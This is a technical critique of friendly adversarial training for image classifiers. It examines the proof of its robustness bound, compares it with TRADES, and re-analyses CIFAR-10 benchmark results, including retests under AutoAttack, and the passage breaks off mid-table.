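$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)&=\Pr[f(X)\ne Y],\\
\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)&=\Pr[f(X)=Y\ \text{and some } X'\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[X]\ \text{has } f(X')\ne f(X)],\\
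\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)&=\Pr[\text{some } X'\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[X]\ \text{has } f(X')\ne Y].
\end{aligned}$$

Natural risk is one minus natural accuracy, and adversarial risk is one minus true robust accuracy. Boundary risk is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

Adversarial risk is the sum of the other two. If the classifier gets *X* wrong, the attacker can leave it alone, since *X* lies in its own ball, so every natural mistake counts towards adversarial risk. If the classifier gets *X* right, the attacker succeeds exactly when the predicted label changes somewhere in the ball. These cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up:

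$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, misclassified 12.7% of test images when they were unaltered and 54.2% under PGD-20. Its boundary risk on the test set was therefore at least 41.5%.

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the classifier with lower natural risk has higher boundary risk. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural risk, but its boundary risk is 1 because an attacker can move any point into the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural risk of ½, but it has no boundary, so its boundary risk is 0 and its adversarial risk is only ½.

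### Theorem 1 and its proof

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues consider any non-negative surrogate loss ℓ that is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any classifier and any distribution of data,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(f(X'),Y),$$

$$\ell^*=\begin{cases}\min \ell(f(X'),Y)+\rho & \text{if } f(X')\ne Y,\\ \max \ell(f(X'),Y) & \text{if } f(X')=Y.\end{cases}$$

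They label the natural term "For standard test accuracy" and the other, which we can call the friendly term, "For robust test accuracy".

The definition of ℓ* does not specify which *X′* decides between the two cases. The proof works if the upper case applies whenever the ball contains a misclassified point and the minimum is taken only over misclassified points. A minimum over the whole ball could be attained at a correctly classified point with a loss near zero, and the inequality could then fail.

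With that reading, the proof is a chain of three inequalities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)&=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)\\
&\le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)\\
&\le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)\\
&\le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y)+\mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(f(X'),Y).
\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality replaces natural risk with the average natural loss. This is valid because the loss is at least 1 on every mistake and never negative elsewhere.

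The second replaces boundary risk with the whole adversarial risk, which is also valid because boundary risk is one part of adversarial risk. The paper's justification is slightly wrong, though, because it equates adversarial risk with the probability that the prediction changes somewhere in the ball. This leaves out pictures that the network gets wrong throughout their balls.

The third inequality compares adversarial risk with the friendly term one picture at a time. If the ball around a picture contains a misclassified point, the picture adds 1 to the error count and at least 1 + ρ to the friendly term. If the ball contains none, the picture adds 0 to the error count and at least 0 to the friendly term.

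After the second inequality, the chain has only established that adversarial risk is no greater than itself plus a non-negative number. All the content is in the last step, which proves on its own that

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)\le\mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(f(X'),Y).$$

The bound therefore holds without the natural term, and deleting that term would make it tighter. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues could have made the term useful by keeping boundary risk in the second line and counting ℓ* only for pictures that the network classifies correctly before the attack. As it stands, the theorem does not justify including a natural loss in training.

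### The loss has to be in base 2

Cross-entropy normally uses natural logarithms, which means it doesn't meet the theorem's condition. A misclassified picture can have a loss as low as ln 2, or about 0.69, because its correct label can have a probability of up to ½. With base-2 logarithms this minimum is 1, which is just enough to meet the condition for any number of classes.

This can make the inequality false. Suppose the network gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on each of four pictures before any attack, and the lowest probabilities an attacker can reach are 0.99, 0.99, 0.3 and 0.01. The adversarial risk is then 0.5. With natural logarithms and ρ = 0.1, the natural term is 0.01 and the friendly term is 0.40. Their sum is 0.41, which is less than the adversarial risk.

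Hongyang Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a loss of at least 1 at the decision boundary and writing their logistic loss in base 2. Switching to base 2 multiplies cross-entropy by 1.44 and doesn't change which network minimises it, so the flaw is easy to repair. All losses below are in base 2.

### A worked comparison

Suppose there are two classes and four equally likely pictures, and the network classifies all four correctly before the attack. The correct label's lowest probability in the ball around each picture is 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.01, respectively. For the last two pictures, the probability starts above ½ and can fall below it, so somewhere in the ball it equals ½, where the loss is 1. With ρ = 0.1, each of these two pictures adds 1.1 to the friendly total.

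| Lowest probability of the correct label | Can the attacker succeed? | Friendly loss ℓ* | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | No | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 1.10 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | Yes | 1.10 | 6.64 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.77** | **2.32** |

Both averages are above the true risk of 0.5, and the friendly one is much closer. Most of the difference comes from the last picture.

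The friendly bound is tighter in the sense that, for a fixed network, it is usually lower while still exceeding the adversarial risk. In the two-class example, however, the friendly loss is larger than the maximum loss when the lowest probability on a picture is between about 0.467 and 0.5, because the theorem adds ρ. At 0.49, for instance, the maximum loss is 1.03 and the friendly loss is 1.10.

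### The bound behind TRADES

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues call their bound tighter than that of conventional methods "e.g., TRADES", which they describe as always taking the maximum of ℓ(*f*(*X′*), *Y*). That describes standard adversarial training. The TRADES theorem has a different form:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{X'\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[X]}\phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big).$$

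The bound covers two classes, with labels −1 and +1, and *f* now returns a score whose sign is the predicted label. The surrogate loss is φ, and 𝓡_φ is its average on natural inputs. Stars mark the lowest values any classifier could reach. The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess loss into a limit on excess natural errors, and λ can be any positive number.

The last term compares the score at *X′* with the score at *X* without using the correct label, so a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout a ball can make this term small. The TRADES bound needs its natural term to account for such mistakes, whereas the friendly term already does so in Theorem 1.

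Neither bound is always tighter. In the four-picture example, suppose the network gives each unaltered picture a probability of 0.95 for the correct label, and the score is the logarithm of the odds. Theorem 1 then gives 0.85, while the TRADES bound with logistic loss is above 1.3 for every λ. The TRADES bound can be tighter for a network that is barely wrong about every point in every ball. The adversarial risk is then 1, and a small enough λ brings the TRADES bound as close to 1 as we like, while Theorem 1 gives about 2.1.

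The word "tight" also means different things in the two papers. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues prove that for any level of excess risk there is some distribution, classifier and λ for which their bound is almost exact, but it need not be accurate on a particular dataset. When they tested it on a network that tells handwritten 1s from 3s, the two sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007. The adversarial risk itself was about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it was bounding. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues also call their bound tight in their conference slides, but they prove no matching result.

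### A tighter bound can pick the less robust network

Training compares networks with one another, so what matters is how a bound ranks them. Here are two networks on the same four pictures, again with ρ = 0.1:

| | Lowest probabilities of the correct label | Adversarial risk | Friendly term | Average maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.67 |
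| Network B | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The friendly term is a tighter bound than the maximum loss for network A and equals it for network B. Minimising the friendly term would select network A, which an attacker can fool on one picture in four, while minimising the maximum loss would select network B, which no permitted attack can fool. Other numbers would reverse the result, so we can't choose a training loss by tightness alone.

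Certified training offers experimental evidence for the same point. These methods compute limits on a network's outputs that provably hold throughout the ball, and train on the worst outputs within those limits. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained one MNIST network with several ways of computing the limits. The loosest, interval bounds, tracks the range of each value in the network separately, without accounting for how the values depend on one another. It gave 86.8% certified robustness, the share of pictures the network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change. hBox, a provably tighter method, gave 83.7%, and two tighter ones gave about 70%.

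Jovanović and colleagues show that a perfect optimiser would never do worse with the provably tighter method, so they look for the cause in the optimisation. They find that the tighter methods produce losses that jump suddenly or react strongly to small changes in the weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts this explanation and proposes smoothing the loss so that training can use tight bounds. These results don't transfer directly to friendly training, which involves no certificates. The choice of network A also shows that even perfect optimisation of the friendly term would not be enough.

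### The update does not follow the bound

The friendly term also has an optimisation problem, because it can stay the same while the network improves. In the four-picture example, suppose training raises the lowest probability on the third picture from 0.3 to 0.45. The network is now closer to resisting the attack, and the average maximum loss falls from 2.32 to 2.17. The friendly term stays at 0.77 because the ball still contains a point where the probability is ½, and it falls only once the whole ball is on the correct side of the boundary.

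With two classes, then, the exact friendly term has zero gradient on precisely those pictures that an attacker can push across the boundary, so a model trained by gradient descent on the bound would learn nothing from them.

Friendly adversarial training learns from friendly examples by finding an altered picture, holding it fixed and lowering the loss at that point. This raises the probability of the correct label there and tends to push the decision boundary outwards. After the update, however, the friendly example is at a different point, where the loss may be just as high as before. Danskin's theorem justifies such updates for the maximum of a smooth loss, but it doesn't carry over to the friendly minimum, because that minimum is taken over the set of misclassified points, which changes with the weights. Moving the boundary a little at a time may still be a good way to train, but the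 upper bound doesn't explain why.

Even for the maximum loss, a guarantee needs conditions on the data. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) discusses when driving the worst-case surrogate loss to its minimum also drives adversarial risk to its minimum. No convex loss ensures this for every distribution, and the logistic loss is convex.

The standard counterexample spreads two equally common classes evenly over the same ball of radius ε. The classifier's score is a tiny positive number everywhere except at the centre, where it is a tiny negative number. An attacker can move any point to the centre or away from it, so the adversarial risk is 1, whereas a classifier that always answers "positive" has an adversarial risk of ½. But as the scores shrink towards zero, the worst-case loss approaches its minimum.

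Frank regards such cases as atypical. When the data have a continuous density, the guarantee holds if and only if the best robust classifier is unique in a suitable sense. Frank also bounds how quickly excess adversarial risk falls as excess loss falls. The relation is linear when some classifier has no adversarial risk on the data, which is encouraging for well-separated classes. These results concern the maximum loss with two classes, and Theorem 1 provides no similar results for the friendly loss.

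### What early-stopped PGD computes

PGD-K-τ only approximates ℓ*, and its estimate can be too high or too low. When it finds an adversarial example that the model misclassifies, it may stop at a point whose loss is above the minimum, which makes the bound looser but still valid for that image. When it misses an adversarial example that exists, the estimate can be too low.

In the four-picture example, suppose PGD misses both mistakes and lowers the probability on those pictures only to 0.8. The calculated average is then 0.38, which is below the true risk of 0.5, so it is no longer an upper bound.

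*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy could miss a mistake. With ten classes, a network might give one altered version of a picture a probability of 0.11 for the correct label and about 0.099 for each of the others, which is a correct classification with a loss of 3.18. It might give another version 0.49 for the correct label and 0.51 for a single wrong one, which is a mistake with a loss of only 1.03. An attacker who maximises the loss would choose the first version and report no mistake.

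Robey and colleagues conclude that training on such examples does not guarantee a gain in robustness, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument. This slightly overstates the problem, because a picture is safe if the true maximum loss in its ball is below 1. There is no guarantee when the maximum is higher, as it is for many pictures during training.

Early stopping helps with this failure because it can stop at a mistake that later steps would undo. Robey and colleagues instead propose an attacker that maximises the same logit gap as the C&W attack and a defender that minimises cross-entropy at the resulting point. Friendly training also gives the attacker and defender different objectives, but it searches for a mistake with a small gap rather than the largest one.

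### Natural accuracy

Theorem 1 cannot show that friendly training preserves natural accuracy, because that would require a comparison with a naturally trained network, and the theorem has the same network on both sides of its inequality. It does limit natural risk indirectly, since natural risk never exceeds adversarial risk, but the limit is weak. In the four-picture example, a friendly term of 0.77 guarantees a natural accuracy of at least 23%, while the network classifies every unaltered picture correctly.

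Basic friendly training also leaves out the term labelled "For standard test accuracy", because the update in Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues' Algorithm 2 uses only the loss on the altered picture. The friendly version of TRADES keeps a loss on the unaltered picture, but neither it nor the friendly version of MART minimises the sum in Theorem 1.

Even including a natural loss would not be enough to preserve natural accuracy. In 2019, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, whose loss includes a natural term, and raised the weight on the robustness penalty from 0.1 to 5. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while natural accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, robust models were still less accurate, on average, than naturally trained ones.

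## What did the original experiments find?

Theorem 1 gives no guarantee about natural accuracy, so the claim that robustness need not reduce it depends on experiments. In 2020, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on smaller networks, changing only τ or ε_train. They then trained Wide ResNets to compare with other groups' published results. The comparisons on smaller networks are fairer because those networks all had the same training schedule and faced the same attacks.

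### Changing τ alone

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and an eight-layer convolutional network (Small CNN) on CIFAR-10 with every τ from 0 to 10. They kept ε_train at 8/255, allowed the attack up to ten steps of 0.007, and trained for 80 epochs. They trained each network five times at each setting and plotted the median. The baseline is τ = 10, where the method is the same as standard adversarial training.

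Natural accuracy kept falling as τ grew, while robust accuracy rose and then levelled off after about τ = 2. Zhang and colleagues describe this plateau for both networks under FGSM, PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W attacks at 8/255. At τ = 2, the networks were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training and more accurate on unaltered pictures. This is the paper's best support for the weaker reading of "no trade-off", in which the networks are compared with other adversarially trained networks.

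The step size partly explains the plateau. Five steps of 0.007 are enough to reach the edge of the ε-ball, and once τ reaches 5, even an image that the network misclassifies at the start gets at least five steps. Robust accuracy is therefore unlikely to change much between τ = 5 and τ = 10, so the plateau between τ = 2 and τ = 5 is more informative.

The results also depend on when training stops. Standard adversarial training can keep improving on attacked training pictures while getting worse on attacked test pictures, a problem called robust overfitting. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, a follow-up that shares authors with the original paper, notes that the 2020 comparison used only the weights from the end of training. If standard adversarial training overfits more than friendly training, it might have compared better at an earlier epoch.

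The τ sweep also does not show whether friendly training improved the trade-off curve. Lowering ε_train can raise natural accuracy in standard adversarial training, but this experiment kept ε_train fixed.

### Raising ε_train

The other controlled experiment trained models at bounds larger than the one used in testing. Zhang and colleagues argue that a defence should be stronger than the attack it will face, so a larger bound ought to help as long as training still works at that bound.

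The original experiments compared ResNet-18 models trained with standard adversarial training and with friendly training at τ = 0, 1 and 3. On CIFAR-10, ε_train ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, or about 8 to 38 colour levels. On SVHN, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.06. The step size was ε_train/10. The models were tested at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, with a further PGD-20 test at twice those bounds.

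Friendly training gave higher natural accuracy throughout, and its lead widened as ε_train grew. The robust accuracy of standard adversarial training rose slightly and then dropped sharply, and training basically failed above about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on SVHN. Friendly training kept working at larger values of ε_train. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy at τ = 3 began to drop only above 0.09. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to cross-over mixture returning when the attack runs on for three more steps. They report similar advantages for Small CNN, the friendly version of TRADES, and attacks of up to 20 steps.

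However, the same ε_train can lead to different amounts of change in the two methods. At ε_train = 0.15, each step is 0.015. Under the written algorithm at τ = 0, an attack that fools the network after two steps has changed no colour value by more than 0.03. This is slightly less than the usual test bound, which is itself only about a fifth of ε_train. Standard adversarial training would continue for all ten steps and could change a value by up to 0.15. Friendly training still works with a large ε_train partly because its attacks seldom use the full bound while the network is easy to fool.

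When ε_train rose above about 0.075 on CIFAR-10, both standard and friendly training did badly under C&W, although friendly training's accuracy under PGD kept rising. Zhang and colleagues explain that PGD and C&W follow the gradients of different losses and so produce different kinds of adversarial examples. Training on more PGD examples therefore makes a network more resistant to PGD, but not necessarily to C&W.

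That may be correct, but true robust accuracy can be no higher than accuracy under the most damaging attack. If accuracy under C&W is the lower of the two and is falling, a rise under PGD doesn't show that the network has become more robust. The useful range of ε_train on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to end near 0.075, about half the largest value tested.

### Why standard training fails at large bounds

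Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of standard training to cross-over mixture, but other work from the same year points to a more general difficulty with optimisation. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a large bound scatters the gradients that training follows and makes the outcome more sensitive to the learning rate. Gradually raising ε from a small value, as researchers often do with the learning rate, stabilised training at high learning rates and sped it up at low ones. Zhang and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every bound they tested, so standard training may have failed partly because the schedule was wrong for large bounds.

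*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) found that adversarial training from random weights could not reduce the loss enough at large perturbation bounds (ε), even on the training images. Starting from the final weights of a network trained at a smaller ε reduced the loss substantially. A network can therefore learn from strong attacks at these larger bounds if it starts from suitable weights.

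Later methods also reached such bounds by increasing ε in stages. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) describes training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while raising ε from 12/255 to 16/255 in the last quarter of training. The final value is about 0.063, just past the point where Zhang and colleagues' standard training failed. (The method also changes the loss and the attack, so the schedule can't take all the credit.)

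Friendly training resembles these warm-ups because its examples are mild while the network is weak. It would help whether the underlying problem is cross-over mixture or poor optimisation early in training, so the sweep can't distinguish between the two. Standard adversarial training with a gradually increasing ε would have been a useful baseline.

### Wide ResNet and standard training

For the main results, Zhang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, using the hand-set schedule that raises τ from 0 to 2. They tested with a perturbation bound of 0.031, about the usual 8/255. The results below for friendly adversarial training come from their code repository and are medians of five training runs.

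| Method | Natural | PGD-20 | C&W | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% | 56.10% |
| CAT | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% | 57.17% |
| DAT | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% | 63.53% |
| Friendly, ε_train = 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% | 65.52% |
| Friendly, ε_train = 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% | 65.94% |

One version of the paper gives slightly different medians, including 89.61% natural accuracy and 46.45% accuracy under PGD-20 for friendly training at 8/255. The paper also calls the network WRN-34-10 in one place and WRN-32-10 in another. Neither discrepancy affects the comparison much.

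At 8/255, friendly training gained two points of natural accuracy over standard training and matched it under PGD-20 and C&W. At 16/255, it lost 0.3 points of natural accuracy and gained four points under PGD-20 and nearly two under C&W. Interpolating linearly between the two friendly results gives robust accuracy of about 49.4% under PGD-20 and 48.4% under C&W at the standard network's natural accuracy of 87.30%. Both are higher than with standard training, so on these numbers friendly training improved the trade-off.

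This depends on the baseline, which Zhang and colleagues did not train. They copied the first three rows from Wang, Ma and colleagues' *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019), the paper that introduced DAT. The standard row originally came from Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained against PGD-7, while friendly training used attacks of up to ten steps.

Differences in implementation can be as large as the gain from friendly training. When Hongyang Zhang and colleagues reran Mądry and colleagues' method on WRN-34-10, they got a natural accuracy of 85.49% instead of 87.30%. Friendly training's lead in natural accuracy would be larger against that lower baseline, but a better-tuned baseline could equally reduce it.

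The CAT row is another warning. On Wide ResNet, CAT's natural accuracy is almost ten points below that of standard training. But Wang, Ma and colleagues also trained an eight-layer network with each method, using the same optimiser and number of epochs, and found the opposite order:

| Eight-layer network, CIFAR-10 | Natural | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
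| CAT | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| DAT | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |

CAT may suit small networks better. Or the Wide ResNet rows may come from different training set-ups, in which case the ranking is weak evidence about the methods. DAT had already used weaker attacks early in training to gain natural accuracy before friendly training did. On the small network, it gained almost six points and also improved robustness.

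The FGSM column deserves the least weight. Friendly training leads standard training by more than nine points under FGSM, but by only 0.3 points under PGD-20 when both train at 8/255. FGSM results also change a good deal with the attack's starting point. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues tested one released TRADES network and measured 61.06% accuracy under FGSM when the attack started from the original picture and 67.00% when it started from a random point nearby.

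### The friendly versions of TRADES

Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with its friendly version at β = 1 and β = 6. The attacks started from the original image, as the TRADES paper describes, and the friendly results are medians of three runs on WRN-34-10.

| Method | Natural | PGD-20 | C&W | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | – | 56.38% |
| Friendly TRADES, β = 1, 8/255 | 89.94% | 49.70% | 49.35% | 61.00% |
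| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% | 61.06% |
| Friendly TRADES, β = 6, 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% | 61.97% |
| Friendly TRADES, β = 6, 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% | 61.73% |

At β = 1, the friendly version had higher natural accuracy and higher accuracy under PGD-20, although its lead of 0.56 points under PGD-20 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.65 across its runs. At β = 6 with ε_train = 8/255, it gained 1.68 points of natural accuracy but lost 0.63 points under PGD-20. At the same β with ε_train = 16/255, it lost 0.53 points of natural accuracy but gained 0.51 points under PGD-20.

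Lowering β makes a similar exchange without any change to the attack. The ResNet-18 results published by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues show how much each accuracy changes:

| β (ResNet-18, TRADES) | Natural | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Lowering β from 5 to 3 raised natural accuracy by 2.10 points and reduced accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.97 points, a loss of 0.46 points of robustness for each point of natural accuracy gained. Friendly TRADES at 8/255 lost 0.38 points for each point gained. These rates are close enough that friendly TRADES may have done little more than move along the existing trade-off curve.

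The Wide ResNet results could also support a more favourable conclusion. At a natural accuracy of 86.60%, a straight line between the TRADES results at β = 1 and β = 6 gives 53.2% robust accuracy, 2.7 points below friendly TRADES. But the ResNet-18 results do not follow a straight line. At β = 2, for example, robust accuracy is about 1.5 points higher than a line between β = 1 and β = 5 would predict. Wide ResNets trained with TRADES at β = 3 and β = 4 would have shown whether friendly TRADES improved the trade-off curve, but the paper doesn't include any.

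The source of one baseline number is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues attribute the TRADES rows to the original paper, and the natural and PGD-20 figures match it. But they list the C&W figure for β = 6 as 54.47%, while the original paper reports 81.24%. The lower figure probably comes from retesting the released network with a much stronger version of the attack, which would make it the fairer one.

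### MART and a deeper network

The published TRADES code started its attack from a random point, contrary to the paper's description, so Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a random start. In the appendix they also tested a released MART network and its friendly version, and trained the deeper WRN-58-10. For these comparisons they ran the attacks on the released networks themselves, so these baselines are more reliable than the copied ones, though other people had trained the networks. Every network in the table used β = 6.

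| Network | Method | Natural | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 84.92% | 57.18% | 54.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | Friendly TRADES, 8/255 | 86.38% | 56.65% | 54.51% |
| WRN-34-10 | Friendly TRADES, 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.67% | 54.62% |
| WRN-34-10 | MART | 83.62% | 58.24% | 53.67% |
| WRN-34-10 | Friendly MART, 8/255 | 86.40% | 57.89% | 52.28% |
| WRN-34-10 | Friendly MART, 16/255 | 84.39% | 59.13% | 52.85% |
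| WRN-58-10 | Friendly TRADES, 8/255 | 87.09% | 57.17% | 55.43% |
| WRN-58-10 | Friendly TRADES, 16/255 | 85.28% | 58.39% | 55.89% |
| WRN-58-10 | Friendly MART, 8/255 | 87.10% | 58.57% | 52.73% |
| WRN-58-10 | Friendly MART, 16/255 | 85.19% | 59.82% | 53.01% |

The random start raised every PGD-20 score for TRADES by about half a point or slightly more, but didn't change the comparison. The natural accuracy of friendly TRADES at 8/255 also changed, from 86.60% to 86.38%. The attack's starting point can't affect accuracy on unaltered images, so either one figure is wrong or the two tables describe different sets of runs.

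The deeper network, WRN-58-10, improved all the friendly training results, by about 0.7 to 0.9 points of natural accuracy and 0.5 to 0.7 points under PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues did not train it with ordinary TRADES or MART, so these rows show the benefit of a larger network, not of friendly training.

Friendly MART has the largest gain in natural accuracy of any comparison, 2.78 points over MART at a training bound of 8/255, but also the clearest loss under C&W. At 16/255, it is 0.89 points more accurate than MART under PGD-20 and 0.82 points less accurate under C&W. C&W fools these networks more often than PGD-20 does, so friendly MART is probably less robust than MART at both bounds.

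### "Without compromising the natural generalization"

Subtracting each baseline's results from those of its friendly version makes the abstract's claim easier to judge. The TRADES rows here use the test without a random start.

| Baseline | Friendly ε_train | Natural | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | +2.04 | +0.33 | +0.02 |
| Standard | 16/255 | −0.30 | +4.06 | +1.85 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 8/255 | +1.30 | +0.56 | – |
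| TRADES, β = 6 | 8/255 | +1.68 | −0.63 | −0.18 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 16/255 | −0.53 | +0.51 | −0.11 |
| MART | 8/255 | +2.78 | −0.35 | −1.39 |
| MART | 16/255 | +0.77 | +0.89 | −0.82 |

The standard and β = 1 comparisons at 8/255, which involve the two least robust baselines, are the only ones that show no loss in any column. In all four comparisons with the more robust baselines, friendly training lost some accuracy under C&W. It raised natural accuracy in three of them and lowered it in the fourth, against TRADES with β = 6 at 16/255. The change under PGD-20 was more favourable than under C&W in five of the six comparisons that included both attacks. The exception was TRADES with β = 6 at 8/255. Friendly training generates its examples by stopping PGD on cross-entropy early, so it may have prepared the networks better for PGD-20 than for C&W.

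These results are reasonable evidence that friendly training can improve on standard adversarial training, but much weaker evidence that it improves on a well-tuned TRADES or MART. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues write that the τ sweep reflects a trade-off between natural and robust accuracy, which τ helps to manage. This claim is more modest than the one in their abstract and fits the results better.

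Both papers that supplied the baselines also report about 95% natural accuracy for natural training on a Wide ResNet, so the figures needed to test the stronger reading were available. That accuracy is roughly six points above the best result from friendly training in the comparison with standard training. Friendly training recovered about a quarter of the natural accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' network had lost.

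The robust accuracies are also provisional because Zhang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein presented at the same 2020 conference. A gain of a fraction of a percentage point under PGD-20 could easily disappear under a stronger attack.

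## Do the gains hold under stronger attacks and matched training?

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared basic friendly training with standard adversarial training. They used the same training settings for both and tested every network with AutoAttack. Friendly training still had higher natural accuracy, but its robust accuracy was about two to three points lower.

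### One recipe, three schedules

Pang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 with no extra data and a perturbation bound of 8/255 in both training and testing. They trained for 110 epochs and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 105. The training attack was PGD-10 with a step size of 2/255. For each network, they reported results from the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, measured with five random restarts.

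Pang and colleagues trained the friendly networks the same way, but with early-stopped attacks. They tried three schedules, each raising τ by one at two chosen epochs. A schedule that started τ at 0, as Zhang and colleagues' did, ended with τ at 2.

| Network | Epochs at which τ rises | Natural | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | PGD-10 minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard training | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% | 5.07 |
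| ResNet-18 | 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% | 6.05 |
| ResNet-18 | 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% | 7.18 |
| ResNet-18 | 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% | 6.94 |
| WRN-34-10 | Standard training | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 4.41 |
| WRN-34-10 | 40 and 70 | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% | 5.87 |
| WRN-34-10 | 40 and 100 | 88.25% | 55.49% | 49.44% | 6.05 |
| WRN-34-10 | 60 and 100 | 88.81% | 56.41% | 49.81% | 6.60 |

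Under PGD-10 alone, the original claim looks about right. Natural accuracy rose by two to four points, and robust accuracy fell by about one point at most. But AutoAttack fooled the networks trained with friendly adversarial training on roughly 190 to 275 more of the 10,000 test images than those trained with standard adversarial training.

Pang and colleagues don't report how much these rows vary across repeated runs. When they trained TRADES five times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack was between 0.10 and 0.24 points. Six drops of about two points or more are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though some of the smaller changes under PGD-10 could be.

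On WRN-34-10, friendly training lost between 0.9 and 1.3 points of AutoAttack accuracy for each point of natural accuracy it gained. In the same paper, switching from TRADES to standard adversarial training with otherwise similar settings raised natural accuracy from 85.48% to 87.38% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 53.80% to 51.93%, a nearly one-for-one trade. Friendly training on the larger network therefore seems to move along the existing trade-off curve.

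ResNet-18 had a better trade-off, losing 0.5 to 0.8 points of robust accuracy for each point of natural accuracy gained. This might be better than what standard adversarial training achieves with a smaller ε_train, but we can't tell because the comparison doesn't include networks trained that way.

The retest also covers only part of the original method. It kept ε_train at 8/255 and seems to have stopped at τ = 2, so it did not test τ = 3 or the 16/255 setting that Zhang and colleagues used to gain robustness. A higher τ would probably recover some of the lost robustness but reduce natural accuracy. On both networks, the schedule with its second increase at epoch 70 kept the most accuracy under AutoAttack.

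Pang and colleagues also tested a simpler way to start with weaker attacks, by raising ε from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs of standard adversarial training. On ResNet-18, this changed natural accuracy by less than 0.3 points and AutoAttack accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Starting with weaker attacks for that long therefore can't explain friendly training's gain of three to four points in natural accuracy. The gain probably comes from using weaker attacks for much longer, which would also explain why robustness suffers.

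### What PGD-10 misses

Pang and colleagues' other tests of the standard ResNet-18 suggest that the choice of loss matters more than increasing the number of steps beyond ten. All the PGD attacks below used a step size of 2/255 and five restarts.

| Attack on the standard ResNet-18 | Accuracy |
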